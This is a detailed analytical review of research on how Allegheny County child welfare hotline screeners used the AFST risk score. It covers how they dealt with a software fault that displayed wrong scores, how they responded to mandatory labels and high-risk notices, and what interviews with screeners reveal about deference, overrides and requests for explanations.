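Three of the four results have the expected sign. The exception involves the Coles, and Cheng and Chouldechova's regression leads to the same puzzle. Each additional step in the shown score goes with a screen-in rate about 1.1 points higher, so a shown score of 11 instead of 16 should lower the Coles' rate by nearly 6 points. But the regression also adds 12 points when the shown score is too low, which puts the Coles between 6 and 7 points above the Reeds. This figure is rough because the regression uses a single term for all underestimates.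 Still, both methods indicate that families whose scores were too low differed from the others.

The errors also distorted comparisons by race, because scores were too high more often for referrals about white children than for those about Black children. Among referrals with the same displayed score, screeners screened in those about Black children at a rate 3.5 percentage points higher, which looks like bias. But the difference came largely from the software's errors. When Cheng and Chouldechova accounted for whether the score was too low or too high, the gap shrank to 0.2 points and was no longer statistically distinguishable from zero. The analysis can't rule out past discrimination in the records used to calculate the scores.

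### Senior and junior screeners

De-Arteaga and colleagues thought that prior experience might have protected screeners from wrong scores. Many had learned the job before the tool existed and knew how to interpret the raw records. This leaves open whether screeners hired after the launch would do as well.

Cheng and Chouldechova classed 11 screeners as senior because they had handled at least 300 referrals each before and after the launch. They classed 16 as junior because they had started after the launch and handled at least 300, and counted the other 49 as temporary. All three groups encountered similar shares of right and wrong scores.

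Junior screeners' decisions followed the score slightly more closely than senior screeners' did. Among otherwise similar referrals, each additional point of displayed score corresponded to a screen-in rate 1.1 percentage points higher for junior screeners and 0.8 points higher for senior ones. Junior screeners were also less likely to screen in referrals overall. At a score of 10, their screen-in rate was about 7 percentage points lower than senior screeners'. By comparison, a five-point difference in score corresponded to an increase only 1.5 points larger for junior screeners than for senior ones.

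The 1.1 for junior screeners may reflect something other than greater deference to the score. The score summarises records, so a junior screener who read the records carefully would often agree with it. Temporary screeners, whose figure was about 0.7, did not rely on the score more than senior screeners did, although most of them presumably had less practice. The sample for this comparison also runs to December 2019. By then, more than a quarter of referrals triggered a notice with no number, and the regression treats those scores as if screeners had seen them.

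Experience made no detectable difference to how screeners corrected errors. Among referrals without the mandatory label, screen-in rates were higher when the score was too low, by 14 percentage points for senior screeners, 15 for junior screeners and 14 for temporary ones. This counts against the idea that only people who have worked without a score can resist a wrong one. But junior screeners may have learned from senior colleagues, and a supervisor made the final decision on their referrals too, which could have evened out differences between screeners. An agency whose supervisors had never worked without a score might get a different result.

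### What screeners had besides the number

Allegheny's screeners were unusually well placed to avoid being misled by this fault, because it removed facts from the model's inputs but left them in the records that screeners could open. A screener who looked up the boyfriend would have found his jail stay even if the software had missed it. De-Arteaga and colleagues consider this access a key reason for the good results.

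Screeners would find it harder to override scores that were wrong for other reasons. If the data warehouse had attached another man's jail record to the boyfriend, the mistake could have affected the score and also appeared in the file. If the model had given some input far too little weight, the file would have been accurate, but nothing in it would have obviously contradicted the score. Allegheny's screeners coped with missing inputs, but that is a poor guide to how they would cope with a bad model.

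Screeners also had the caller's account, which the first version of the AFST did not use. After hearing the nurse's report that there was nothing to eat at home, a screener might have screened the referral in at a displayed score of 11 without opening any records. The county's data include the type of allegation, but not how frightened the caller sounded or which files the screener read, so it is unclear whether the records or the phone call did more to help screeners counter the wrong numbers. The answer would matter to an agency considering whether to restrict screeners' access to records or the time they have to read them.

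The display may also have helped by showing only a score and none of the inputs behind it. De-Arteaga and colleagues point out that listing the inputs could have made errors either easier or harder to catch. A screener who saw "jail stays: 0" on the screen and a jail stay in the file might have reported the fault within weeks. But screeners who saw a tidy list might have decided they didn't need to open the file, and so had no way to spot the false zero.

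The assessed score is only a rough measure of risk. By the county's figures, given one child whom a court later placed outside the home and one whom it didn't, the first model would rank the placed child as riskier about 70% of the time. Screeners were therefore sometimes right to depart from the assessed score. Better agreement with it shows that they had information beyond the score on the screen, but decisions that agreed with it less could still have been better for the children.

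### Why inflated scores were harder to spot

Screeners responded much less to scores that were too high than to scores that were too low. In the 2020 analysis, they treated too-high scores much like correct ones, except in the highest range, where they were less likely to screen in referrals with inflated scores. Cheng and Chouldechova found a difference of 4 points for scores that were too high, compared with 12 points for scores that were too low.

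The difference makes sense given what screeners can check. They can often find a specific reason to think a score is too low, such as an earlier removal or a jail stay, but there may be no such fact to show that a score is too high. Suppose the nurse's referral should have scored 10 but appears as 15. To reject the 15, the screener has to conclude that nothing in the records justifies it, and a screener with limited time can hardly be sure of having read everything. The screener could reasonably assume that the score reflected something they had missed.

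The two kinds of mistake also have different consequences. Hotline staff fear closing a case on a child who is later hurt, whereas an unnecessary investigation mostly harms the family, and the screener may never hear about it. Cheng and Chouldechova suggest that staff may prefer to err on the side of investigating. They also cite laboratory research in which people moved their predictions toward a machine's advice, a tendency that would make an inflated score harder to disregard.

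There are some signs that inflated scores led screeners to screen in more referrals. The 0.17 in the 2022 regression came mainly from referrals with low assessed scores, and the effect was close to zero at high ones. When De-Arteaga and colleagues fitted a more flexible model, the chance of a screen-in rose with the size of the overestimate, while the share of screened-in families who later received services stayed roughly flat. For scores that were too low, both rates had risen, which suggested that those families were riskier. A rise in screen-ins alone is what one would expect if the displayed score influenced screeners. De-Arteaga and colleagues instead read the flat share as a sign that the additional investigations may have been as justified as the others. Large overestimates were rare, so the estimates are too imprecise to settle the matter.

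### After the repair

The repair in February 2019 seems to allow a comparison of decisions made under wrong and correct scores. In Cheng and Chouldechova's regressions for referrals about Black or white children, the screen-in rate rose by 0.6 percentage points with each point of displayed score while the fault was active, and by 1.9 percentage points from February to December 2019. Taken at face value, screeners followed the score about three times as closely once it was correct.

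Part of that change would have occurred even if screeners had not changed their habits, because errors in a score weaken its relationship with everything else, including screeners' judgments. When Cheng and Chouldechova accounted for whether each score was too low or too high, the earlier figure doubled to 1.2.

The rest could have several causes, because the county had replaced both the model and the display about two months before the repair. The new model used birth records for the first time and dropped public benefits and most behavioural health records. Screeners may have agreed with the new scores more often because the scores now reflected what callers said, because the protocol notices influenced their decisions, or because they trusted the tool more. The regression can't separate these explanations.

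The county's two impact evaluations don't help with this either. The first covered referrals from December 2016 to May 2018, when the fault was active throughout, and the county says it isn't clear whether technical problems affected the findings. In the second, *Impact Evaluation of a Predictive Risk Modeling Tool for Allegheny County*, Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince (2023) took 27 October 2019 as the date the new model was fully in place. They compared the following 17 months mainly with the period before August 2016, when screeners had no score, so their main comparison leaves out the years of wrong scores. They also caution that they could not fully separate the new model's effects from those of other policy changes or COVID-19.

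## How Allegheny screeners responded to mandatory labels and high-risk notices

Screeners who can already see the score learn little more about the family from a label. On the first AFST screen, the mandatory label added only that a placement score, and not just a re-referral score, was high. This was useful, but the label also affected screeners in ways unrelated to prediction. They learned from it what managers wanted, and they now needed a supervisor's explicit approval to close the referral.

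Suppose the nurse's referral has a placement score of 18, but the screener has learned that the children eat at their grandmother's every evening and thinks the county should close the case. Without the label, the screener could simply recommend closing it, but the label means the screener has to argue against a county rule. A screener who follows the rule to avoid that argument may not trust the model at all.

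### How often screeners complied

By two counts, supervisors allowed the hotline to close at least a third of the referrals labeled mandatory. In their 2020 paper, which covers August 2016 to December 2017, De-Arteaga and colleagues found that the hotline screened in 66% of the referrals that showed the label. The rate was 57% when the label was wrong because the correct placement score was below 18. Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Impact Evaluation Summary of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool* (2019) reports 61% concurrence with the label for December 2016 to November 2018.

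These rates don't measure the label's effect, because screeners would have investigated many of the same families without it. In their 2022 paper, De-Arteaga and colleagues calculated scores for referrals from before the launch, when screeners saw neither a score nor a label. The hotline had screened in 65% of the referrals that would have been labeled mandatory. After the launch, it screened in 77% of such referrals, an increase of 12 percentage points. The 77% is higher than the 66% in the 2020 paper because the later paper reports higher screen-in rates throughout, without explaining why.

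Before the launch, the developers found that the hotline had closed only about a quarter of the referrals the label would cover. Compared with that, 61% concurrence looks like a fall in screen-ins. But both rates in the 2022 paper point to a rise, so the developers' figure and the 61% probably come from different sets of referrals.

Screeners also saw the label much less often than the county had planned. The software fault that produced wrong scores removed it from most of the referrals that should have had it, as the counts in the 2022 paper show:

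| Correct placement score | Label appeared | Label did not appear |
|---|---|---|
| 18 or higher | 891 | 1,958 |
| Below 18 | 41 | 8,056 |

The county had expected the label to appear on 24% of referrals, and 26% of those in the study qualified for it. But a software fault hid it on 69% of the qualifying referrals, so it appeared on only 932 of 10,946, or about one in twelve. Screeners may take a rare alert more seriously than one that appears on a quarter of referrals, so compliance might have been lower if the software had worked.

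### The change after the launch

The regression in the 2022 paper has four terms for the label. The last column of the table comes from a version of the regression that gives results directly in percentage points.

| What the term measures | Log-odds of a screen-in | Percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Referral assessed as mandatory, before the launch | −0.22 | −4.7 |
| Change for such referrals after the launch, relative to others | +1.17 | +19.8 |
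| Label wrongly missing | −0.22 | −4.5 |
| Label wrongly shown | +0.72 | +13.3 |

The regression coefficient of 1.17 means that the mandatory group's odds of being screened in rose by a factor of about 3.2 relative to other referrals. The group's own odds rose by a factor of 1.8, from 65:35 to 77:23. Over the same period, the hotline reduced its screen-in rate for all other referrals from 61% to 49%, which multiplied their odds by about 0.6. Dividing 1.8 by 0.6 gives roughly 3, close to the regression's 3.2. Almost half of the relative change therefore came from screening out more of the other referrals. De-Arteaga and colleagues point out that the county can investigate only so many families, so a rule that adds investigations at the top of the scale may also affect families who never get a label.

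The timing suggests that the launch caused the change. Screen-in rates at each score were similar in 2015 and the first seven months of 2016, so the change had not already begun before the launch. When the researchers compared only the three months before the launch with December 2016 to February 2017, the term for the mandatory group was 1.53, if anything larger than in the full data.

In the main regression, the relationship between each point of assessed score and the decision barely changed after the launch, but a jump appeared at the threshold, as one would expect if screeners responded to the label and paid little attention to the number. But in a check that gave more weight to referrals in different parts of the scale, decisions on high-scoring referrals followed the score more closely after the launch than before, so the number probably had some influence there too.

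### When the label was missing

The 12-point rise can't simply be credited to the label. Some referrals assessed as mandatory should have shown the label but didn't, and the hotline screened them in at about the same rate as those that showed it.

De-Arteaga and colleagues offer two explanations. Most of these referrals still showed a fairly high score, which could have worried screeners without any instruction. The tool may also have led screeners to pay more attention to the family's history in the county's records. In that case the label could have had an indirect effect, because a screener who had seen it on several families with long records might begin to treat similar families as mandatory even when the displayed score was only 16.

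But the equal rates could also hide a direct effect of the label. Of the referrals that wrongly lacked the label, 86% also displayed a score that was too low, and families whose displayed scores were too low tended to cause more concern than their assessed scores indicated. That concern would have raised their screen-in rate and could have offset the effect of the missing label.

The regression partly separates the two. Among referrals whose scores were too low, those without the label were 4.5 percentage points less likely to be investigated than those that kept it. The more flexible model, which also accounts for how far the score was off, gives a larger effect of −0.37 in log-odds, which would lower a 77% chance of a screen-in to about 70%.

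Part of this difference may come from the families rather than the label. A small error can remove the label from a placement score of 18, while a score of 20 can drop a point or two and keep it, so families who lost the label were probably closer to the threshold. The regression controls only for the highest score from either model. The label most likely still had a modest effect, but one much smaller than the 1.17 figure.

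A better test of the label's effect would use the 721 referrals assessed as mandatory for which the screener saw the correct number. The label appeared on 498 of them and was missing from the other 223, presumably because the number came from the re-referral model while the fault had lowered the placement score. De-Arteaga and colleagues don't report separate screen-in rates for the two groups. Comparing those rates would not be a perfect experiment, since the fault did not affect referrals at random, but it would come closer than any published result to showing what the label added.

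### When the label was wrong

Wrongly shown labels test deference more directly, because screeners could see records and hear allegations that might contradict them. Screeners appear to have deferred. The log-odds of a screen-in were 0.90 higher for a referral with both an inflated score and a wrong label than for a correctly scored referral without a label, which would raise a 50% chance to 71%. Screened-in families with wrong labels were also less likely to be accepted for services or to have a closed case reopened. De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest that screeners may have tended towards errors of commission.

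Only 41 referrals had a wrong label, however. If the hotline screened in 30 of them, about ten would have led to services or a reopened case at the overall rate after the launch, which was about a third of screened-in referrals. The regression estimate implies about four instead, so the evidence that these investigations were less justified could depend on about six families. The researchers counted a result as significant only if it would arise by chance less than 1% of the time. In their main regression, neither the rise in screen-ins nor the fall in services met that threshold, though the fall in services did in the version that used percentage points. The 2020 paper's 57% rate for following wrong labels is based on about 40 referrals and has a margin of error of roughly 15 points either way. It therefore doesn't show that screeners recognised wrong labels and followed them less often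 than labels overall, which they followed 66% of the time.

Of the 41 wrongly labeled referrals, 33 had a displayed score that was too high, seven had a correct one, and one had a score that was too low. The eight families whose displayed scores were not too high scored 18 or higher on the re-referral model, so a screener who investigated them had a reason other than the label.

### Scores above the threshold

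Cheng and Chouldechova analysed referrals with and without the label separately. They found that the score no longer predicted the decision when the label was present. One explanation is that the people deciding respond to the label instead of the score, so they treat an 18 and a 20 the same.

This result is weak evidence because a labelled referral could show only 18, 19 or 20. Elsewhere in their data, the screen-in rate rose by about one percentage point with each additional point of the score. At that rate, referrals showing 20 would be screened in only about two percentage points more often than those showing 18. If labels were as rare in their sample as in De-Arteaga and colleagues' data, the sample included around 1,200 labelled referrals, too few to detect such a small difference. The screeners may have ignored the number or given it the same modest weight as on any other call.

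### The highest band before and after the launch

In their 2026 paper, Rittenhouse and colleagues studied 79,725 discretionary referrals over a longer period, from January 2010 to September 2019. For referrals from 2013 onwards, they recalculated every score with a single version of the model and grouped the scores into bands of 1 to 12, 13 to 17 and 18 to 20. This let them compare similar families before and after the launch, even though screeners had seen different scores or none. Screen-ins rose mainly in the highest band, where the default is to investigate.

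The researchers then counted two kinds of mistake. They counted a missed removal when the hotline closed a referral but a court removed a child within six months, and an investigation without a removal when the hotline screened a referral in but no removal followed in that time. In the highest band, missed removals fell and investigations without a removal rose. Rittenhouse and colleagues conclude that the high-risk protocol caught severe cases that the hotline had previously missed.

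The protocol probably did catch such cases, but the same pattern could appear without any improvement in judgment. Suppose that a court will remove a child in ten of 100 high-scoring referrals, whatever the hotline does. If the county investigates 65 of the 100 at random, it will on average miss 3.5 removals, and 58.5 of its investigations will end without a removal. If it investigates 77 at random, it will miss only 2.3 removals, but 69.3 investigations will end without one. A default that only sends more families for investigation will therefore produce both changes.

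The lower score bands provide better evidence that decisions improved. In those bands, investigations without a removal fell while missed removals stayed about the same, so the hotline left more families alone without overlooking more of the serious cases. For nearly all of these referrals, screeners saw a score but no instruction to investigate.

Across all bands, the changes were modest. The rates below are shares of all discretionary referrals:

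| Outcome | Children on the referral | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed removal | White | 1.50% | 1.17% |
| Missed removal | Black | 3.02% | 2.70% |
| Investigation without a removal | White | 37.0% | 35.6% |
| Investigation without a removal | Black | 42.8% | 41.2% |

Missed removals fell by about three per thousand referrals in both groups. For referrals involving Black children, the fall barely reached statistical significance in a one-sided test, which is easier to pass than a two-sided one.

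Removal is also a demanding standard for calling an investigation worthwhile, because an investigator may find real neglect and arrange help at home. Rittenhouse and colleagues therefore also counted investigations in which the investigator substantiated, or confirmed, no allegation. By this measure, unnecessary investigations fell in every band, including the highest. The share of unsubstantiated investigations rose among abuse reports, which the county always investigates, so a general tendency to confirm more allegations doesn't explain the fall.

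An earlier version of the paper, from June 2023, gives a less favourable account of the families whom the protocol added. In it, Rittenhouse and colleagues found that removals among investigated families had generally become more common after the launch, except at the highest scores, and took this as a sign that the protocol had brought in less severe cases. For Black children, they suggested that the tool might be flagging families with a low risk of early removal whom screeners would otherwise have screened out. They also suggested a more hopeful explanation, that earlier investigations allowed the county to help families at home and so avoid removals. De-Arteaga and colleagues' results fit the second explanation somewhat better, because investigated families assessed as mandatory after the launch were, if anything, more likely to receive services or have a case reopened than similar families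 before it.

Two of the paper's three authors, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan, built the AFST under contract, still work with the county on other projects and have interests in a data analytics company. The third, Rittenhouse, discloses no such ties. These ties are a reason for more caution about the paper's interpretation, particularly where it credits the protocol, though they don't make the counts wrong.

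That credit is hard to reconcile with what screeners saw. The period after the launch covers a little over three years, and the high-risk notice existed for less than one of them. Before the notice, screeners had the mandatory label, but in the first 17 months the fault hid it on 69% of the referrals that qualified. Rittenhouse and colleagues write that the fault affected only a small fraction of referrals and did not affect their main analysis, because they used recalculated scores. Recalculating puts each family in the right band, but it doesn't change the fact that screeners handled many of those referrals without seeing the label. Rittenhouse and colleagues acknowledge in a note that some referrals in their highest band would have shown a score below the threshold at the time. The rise in that band is therefore the combined effect of the number, the label, the later notice and whatever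 habits screeners formed around them.

### Differences between screeners

A default may most affect people who would otherwise decide differently from their colleagues. De-Arteaga and colleagues examined seven screeners who had each handled at least 500 referrals both before and after the launch. For referrals assessed as mandatory, the investigation rate rose most for a screener who had rarely investigated such families before.

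Rittenhouse and colleagues also found that, among 29 screeners, the gap between screen-in rates for Black and white children varied less from one screener to the next after the launch. In the highest band, the average gap fell by 6.0 percentage points from 9.2. They attribute this to the default, which leaves less room for individual bias. The default would also pull a screener who was unusually good at recognising harmless high-scoring families towards the average. Their figures on missed removals and unnecessary investigations suggest that the county gained more than it lost, but don't show this for individual screeners.

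### Families on either side of the threshold

Screeners see a notice for a family that scores 18 but not for one that scores 17, even when the two have almost the same predicted risk. If the county investigates families scoring 18 much more often, the notice is a more plausible cause than the small difference in risk. De-Arteaga and colleagues decided against this method for the first model because its inputs, such as counts of earlier events, take discrete values. Predicted risk therefore moves in jumps, and families just above the cutoff may differ in important ways from those just below it.

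In *Child Maltreatment Investigations and Family Well-being*, Rittenhouse, Simon and Lacey (2025) used the threshold to study how investigations affect children's health. Rittenhouse's 2026 paper identifies it as the threshold for Allegheny's high-risk protocol. In the two months after a referral, children just above the threshold had fewer injuries and received more preventive care than children just below it. The results were similar for boys and girls and across races and ages. Children just above the threshold were also more likely to have a parent go to jail, which the researchers take as a sign that investigators discover crimes in the home. They attributed the health benefits to the investigation itself rather than to removals or a parent's arrest.

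If investigations caused these differences, the notice must have led the county to investigate some families it would otherwise have left alone. This is better evidence that the threshold changes decisions than the before-and-after comparisons are, because families just above and just below the threshold have nearly the same risk but a different default. It assumes that the two groups are otherwise alike, which De-Arteaga and colleagues doubted.

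The health results also suggest that screeners who followed the notice against their own judgment may often have made the better decision for the child. The notice matters most for families whose cases the hotline would otherwise have closed, and on average their children seem to have been safer because of the investigation. This is a reason to investigate more families near the threshold, but a county could do that by training its screeners or changing its criteria, without putting an instruction on the screen.

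### Wording, hidden number and approval

When a referral crosses the threshold on the current screen, three things happen together. The words "High-Risk Protocol" appear, the number disappears, and the hotline needs a supervisor's approval to close the case. Each could change the decision in its own way:

- **Wording.** A screener may become more worried after reading "high risk" than after reading "18", although both describe the same family.
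- **Hidden number.** Without the number, neither the screener nor the supervisor can argue that the family only just qualified.
- **Approval.** A screener who wants to close the case has to persuade someone else, while a screener who investigates does not.

A supervisor reviews the screener's recommendation on every referral, so the approval rule is a smaller change than it first appears. But it makes only the person who departs from the default answer for the decision. If a child is later hurt, the supervisor's name is on the override. Having to answer for a decision usually makes people less likely to follow a computer without thinking, but this one-sided accountability could make them defer to the notice more.

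The changes in Allegheny don't isolate any one of these causes. In August 2016, the county introduced the number, the label and the approval rule on the same day. In late 2018, it removed the number from high-risk referrals and kept the approval rule, but it also replaced the model at about the same time and fixed the software fault soon afterwards.

An agency could separate the effects of the label's wording and the hidden number by assigning high-scoring referrals at random to different screens. One group of screeners would see "18", another "18, high risk" and a third only "high risk", all with the same approval rule. To measure the effect of the rule, the agency could keep the screen the same and require approval for only some referrals. Without such a test, a county can't tell from a high compliance rate whether its screeners trust the model, fear blame or are just following procedure.

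### The low-risk notice

Screeners can override the low-risk notice without a supervisor's approval, so it can be used to study the effects of wording and of hiding the numerical score separately from the effect of the approval rule. If screeners still followed the notice closely, the approval rule could not be the reason.

Rittenhouse and colleagues don't report how often screeners follow this notice. In the 2023 version of their paper, they say they saw no marked effect at the bottom of the scale because the original notice applied to few referrals; the county had expected it to cover only 4%. Their low band also includes many referrals for which screeners saw a number, because the notice isn't shown when the household has a young child.

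A compliance rate would need to be compared with the closure rate from before the notice existed. In the first 17 months, the hotline already closed about 70% of the referrals with the lowest displayed scores. If it now closes 75% of referrals with the notice, the notice may have changed very little.

The county created a suitable comparison in October 2019, when it extended the notice to more families. For example, if a referral had a top score of 8 and a youngest child of nine, screeners saw the number in September but the notice by November. If the youngest child was five, they saw the number in both months. If screen-ins fell for families with the older child but not for those with the younger one, the notice would be the likely cause. The model had been in place since July, so a model change would not confound the comparison as it did in 2018. Rittenhouse and colleagues' data end in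 September 2019, just before the notice was extended, because they wanted six months of follow-up before the pandemic. A study of screening decisions alone would not need that follow-up and could use the five months from October to February.

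## How screeners say they use the score

Researchers have questioned Allegheny's screeners and watched them work to learn why they follow or reject the score. The county hired the consulting firm Hornby Zeller Associates to study the launch of the AFST. For its *Process Evaluation* (2018), which the Allegheny County Department of Human Services published, the firm interviewed 12 screeners and eight supervisors in July 2016, just before the launch. It surveyed 16 screeners that September and 18 in early 2017. The office had about 21 screeners, so the surveys reached most of them, but one screener's answer changes a survey percentage by about six points.

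In July 2021, nearly five years after the launch, Kawakami, Sivaraman and colleagues spent about 37.5 hours observing and interviewing nine screeners and four supervisors, who thought aloud as they worked (*Improving Human-AI Partnerships in Child Welfare*, 2022). The screeners took 32 calls, only seven of which led to a recommendation with the tool, and two supervisors made 14 decisions. *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues, 2022) draws on the same visits and adds an analysis of screening records. Because both papers rely on the same 13 people, their interview findings are not independent evidence.

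### Deciding before the score appears

County procedure has screeners rate risk and safety before they run the tool. In the early version, the software locked those ratings once the score appeared, and one screener wanted the county to remove the lock so that people could adjust their ratings later. Cheng and colleagues say screeners settle on a recommendation before they see the score, while Kawakami and colleagues say they do so afterward, perhaps because the timing varies among screeners.

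In early 2017, five of 18 screeners told Hornby Zeller that they rarely or never used the tool to inform their recommendation on referrals without the mandatory label. Three explained that they had formed a recommendation before running it. Seven others said they always or mostly used it.

By 2021, screeners had made a game of predicting the score. One told Kawakami and colleagues that after researching a family they would "gamble on what this score's gonna be". Predicting the score requires reading the records, but it is separate from deciding what to do about the family. Cheng and colleagues watched a screener handle a referral about a boy in juvenile detention whose family had a long history with public services. The screener predicted a high score, got a 20, and still wanted to close the referral, because an investigation would do nothing for a child already in custody.

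Hornby Zeller found that many screeners valued the tool for validating decisions they had already made. In those cases the score makes the screener more confident but doesn't change the decision. The agreement is weaker evidence than it feels, because the screener and the model have often drawn on the same records.

### After a high or surprising score

Most screeners said a high score didn't lead them to search a family's records again. A second search might mean, for example, that the nurse's screener reopens the boyfriend's file after expecting an 8 and seeing a 16. In early 2017, 11 of 18 screeners said they rarely or never went back for a more thorough search of the data warehouse after a high score, and 11 of 18 said the same about the county's child welfare case system. Most explained that they had already searched, though before the launch some screeners had said they checked the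 warehouse for fewer than half of their reports. One screener instead treated the score as a replacement for the search, saying "the score stands for what is pulled".

Screeners may have searched the warehouse more in response to text than to the score. In September 2016, eight of 16 screeners said they searched it every time or almost every time after reading the "dynamic text", which probably named the kinds of public services in the family's records. Only four of 18 later said they always or mostly searched it again after a high score. The questions weren't equivalent, because the earlier one could include a screener's first search. Still, a screener who reads a mention of drug treatment knows where to look, unlike one who sees only a score of 16.

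Hornby Zeller also asked what screeners did when a score seemed wrong. Nine of the 18 told a supervisor, three went back to the records, one relied on research already done and one contacted the technical staff. None of the published answers describes deferring to the score, but screeners might not volunteer that in a survey for their employer. A software fault was producing wrong scores at the time, and it continued for months after these reports to supervisors.

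In 2021, screeners and supervisors talked across their cubicles to make sense of surprising scores. Some also ran the tool without one family member, then with that person included, to see how much the person's records affected the score. One supervisor reran a referral and saw the score drop from 14 to 7, although the inputs didn't seem to have changed. A screener may therefore see several scores before making one recommendation, and an analysis that assumes only one score was shown per referral would miss the others.

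### Guessing what drives the score

In early 2017, 16 of 18 screeners said they understood the data sources behind the score. Kawakami and colleagues found much less understanding in 2021, and one screener asked them how the tool worked. The county had deliberately told its staff little about the model because it worried they would manipulate the inputs to get the score they wanted.

Screeners formed their own theories about what raised the score. Most thought it rose with repeated referrals, involvement with public services, a large number of people on the referral and young children. They were right about repeated referrals and largely right about young children. Their view of public services was partly out of date, since the model had stopped using welfare records in 2018.

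The screeners' theory that larger families get higher scores is harder to judge. The model gives more weight to additional parents and alleged perpetrators, but a larger number of children lowers each child's predicted risk. Kawakami and colleagues therefore treat the theory as only partly correct. But screeners see only the household's highest score, which can still rise with the number of children, so their theory may be a fair description of the scores they see even where it is wrong about the model.

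Another screener told the researchers that allegations had no effect on the score. This had been true of the first version. The screener then added new allegations of neglect and drug use by a caregiver to an old truancy case and reran the score, which went up.

These theories affect decisions because screeners use them to decide how much to discount a score. Suppose the nurse's referral followed five earlier calls, all from parents fighting over custody. A screener who believes those calls produced the score of 16 will disregard it. If the belief is correct, the screener has used information that the model doesn't include. But if the score came mainly from the boyfriend's record, the screener has dismissed a warning for the wrong reason. The screener can't tell from the display which is the case.

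### Reasons for disagreeing, and how often

When researchers saw screeners disagree with the score, it was mostly because of the current situation. Cheng and colleagues watched a screener recommend investigating a mother of four whose referral scored 11. The caller alleged drug use and neglect, some of the children had serious dental problems, and there had been a truancy report a month earlier. The screener would have closed the case if there had been only one or two of these concerns. Another screener rejected a low-risk notice because a mother was allegedly withholding her daughter's psychiatric medicine, and an earlier report had alleged the same thing.

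When screeners thought a score was too high, the reason was often old or irrelevant records. Kawakami and colleagues describe a family whose score seemed high because the tool had counted the father, who was in jail and had no contact with the child. The hotline closed that referral. Six screeners and three supervisors told the researchers that the tool scored families with long histories in public systems too high and those without them too low. One screener said this was because people with private insurance see private therapists, whose records the county doesn't have.

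Five screeners also considered racial bias in who gets reported. One was reviewing the case of a 15-year-old who needed nine root canals, and thought the boy's dentist had failed to report the family because they were white.

Cheng and colleagues measured how often decisions departed from the score by comparing them with a hypothetical rule of investigating every referral that scored 15 or more and closing the rest. The shares below count each child on each discretionary referral from August 2016 to May 2018.

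| | Black children | White children |
|---|---|---|
| Rule would screen in, county screened out | 22.3% | 17.6% |
| Rule would screen out, county screened in | 13.1% | 19.5% |
| Total disagreement | 35.4% | 37.1% |

The figure is 29.5% in the paper's text and 19.5% in its table, but only 19.5% fits the paper's counts of children. If the county had screened in the same number of children without regard to risk, it would have disagreed with the rule for about 45% of Black children and 50% of white children. Its actual decisions agreed with the rule more often, but not by a wide margin.

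Cheng and colleagues used recalculated scores to identify disagreements, so the count doesn't show how often screeners overrode the score they saw. Some apparent disagreements came from screeners who saw a wrong score and followed it. The rule for identifying disagreements also treats scores of 10 to 14 as advice to close the referral, although the display called them "medium" and gave no such advice.

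Screeners' departures from the rule made screen-in rates more equal by race. The rule would have screened in Black children at a rate 20 percentage points higher than white children. The actual gap was 9 points, compared with about 11 before the tool existed. Cheng and colleagues link the difference between the rule and the decisions to the reasons screeners gave, particularly their distrust of scores that seemed to reflect long public records. That explanation is plausible, but the researchers could not test it because the data don't include a screener's reason for each decision.

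It is harder to say whether the departures were good decisions. Cheng and colleagues called a screen-in correct if a court removed the child within two years or someone reported the child again within two months, and a screen-out correct if neither happened. By this standard, the rule would have been right 51.0% of the time and the county was right 46.5%. But screeners said they were judging something different, whether a child was safe now. An investigation can also lead to a removal that would not otherwise have happened, so the county's decisions affected the outcomes the researchers used to judge those decisions.

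### Pressure to agree

Some screeners and supervisors told Kawakami and colleagues that they followed the high-risk notice against their own judgment. They knew that the county's analysts held monthly meetings where they discussed how often the hotline overrode the notice. Nobody knew of an official limit on overrides, but staff sensed that they had exceeded an unspoken one in some months. One person described screeners asking whether they had to send on a referral with a mild allegation because the screen showed "high risk protocol". The answer depended partly on the risk that analysts would accuse them of not using the tool.

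The override process also discouraged staff from using it. They found the written justification tedious, though the designers had intended it to make them pause and reflect. Some had used the text box to point out what they thought were errors in the score, but received replies explaining why the score was right, and several gave up raising objections. Staff believed they disagreed with the tool less often than they used to, partly because they no longer expected their objections to change anything.

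A plain number can have some of the same effect. A supervisor told Cheng and colleagues that with a 16, "per the computer we have to assign that family", but added that the hotline does not decide that way. The county has no rule about what to do with a score of 16. Cheng and colleagues suggest that staff read scores of 15 to 20 as advice to investigate and scores of 1 to 9 as advice to close the case.

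Staff said that scores between about 10 and 14 had little influence. One screener said supervisors complained about "yellow reports", so at least some staff knew these referrals by their colour on the screen. The researchers watched a supervisor close a referral that scored 13, partly to spare investigators who already had heavy caseloads. All four supervisors and some screeners said the score helped most when they were unsure. Relying on it then isn't deference, because their own evidence doesn't favour a different decision. One screener also relied on it more when in a hurry, which is more worrying because a hurried screener may not have looked for contrary evidence.

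### What screeners ask to see

In September 2016, seven of the ten screeners who had an opinion on the first display, a thermometer, found it somewhat or very helpful. Hornby Zeller reversed this result in its summary, reporting that 70% found it of little or no help. The critics wanted a larger number and a better colour scheme, so the display evidently used colour, although the county's description mentions none.

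By 2021, several screeners and supervisors wanted the tool to explain its scores, particularly middling ones. They asked Kawakami and colleagues for a display showing which person on the referral had raised the score and by how much. One suggested listing the three biggest influences. Others wanted to remove a fact and watch the score change, which would be quicker and safer than rerunning the tool without a relative.

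Some screeners also wanted help justifying their decisions to investigators, who never see the score and sometimes complain about the cases they receive. *A Human-Centered Review of the Algorithms* (Saxena, Badillo-Urquiola and colleagues, 2020) had already noted that child welfare workers want to be able to explain such models to one another and to policymakers.

For the nurse's referral, such a display might show that most of the 16 came from the boyfriend's jail record. A screener who had just learned that he moved out in the spring would then have a good reason to discount the score, while a screener who sees only the number has to guess what raised it.

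The county's fear of manipulation is a real objection to disclosure, but secrecy had not prevented manipulation. One worker described holding back when entering allegation types to avoid raising the score unfairly. A screener who does this overrides the score without leaving a record.

Zytek and colleagues designed several kinds of explanation for a child welfare score in *Sibyl* (2021). One screen found past cases with similar characteristics and lined up their histories beside the current family's, showing each referral, investigation and removal on a shared timeline. The designers hoped that evidence from past cases would build trust. Screeners objected that they are discouraged from judging a family by others that resemble it, because this can introduce bias and make predictions fulfil themselves. The designers left the screen out of their formal user study. Kawakami and colleagues later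 used mock-up interfaces to explore what workers needed, in a 2022 paper whose title expresses a similar doubt: *"Why Do I Care What's Similar?"*

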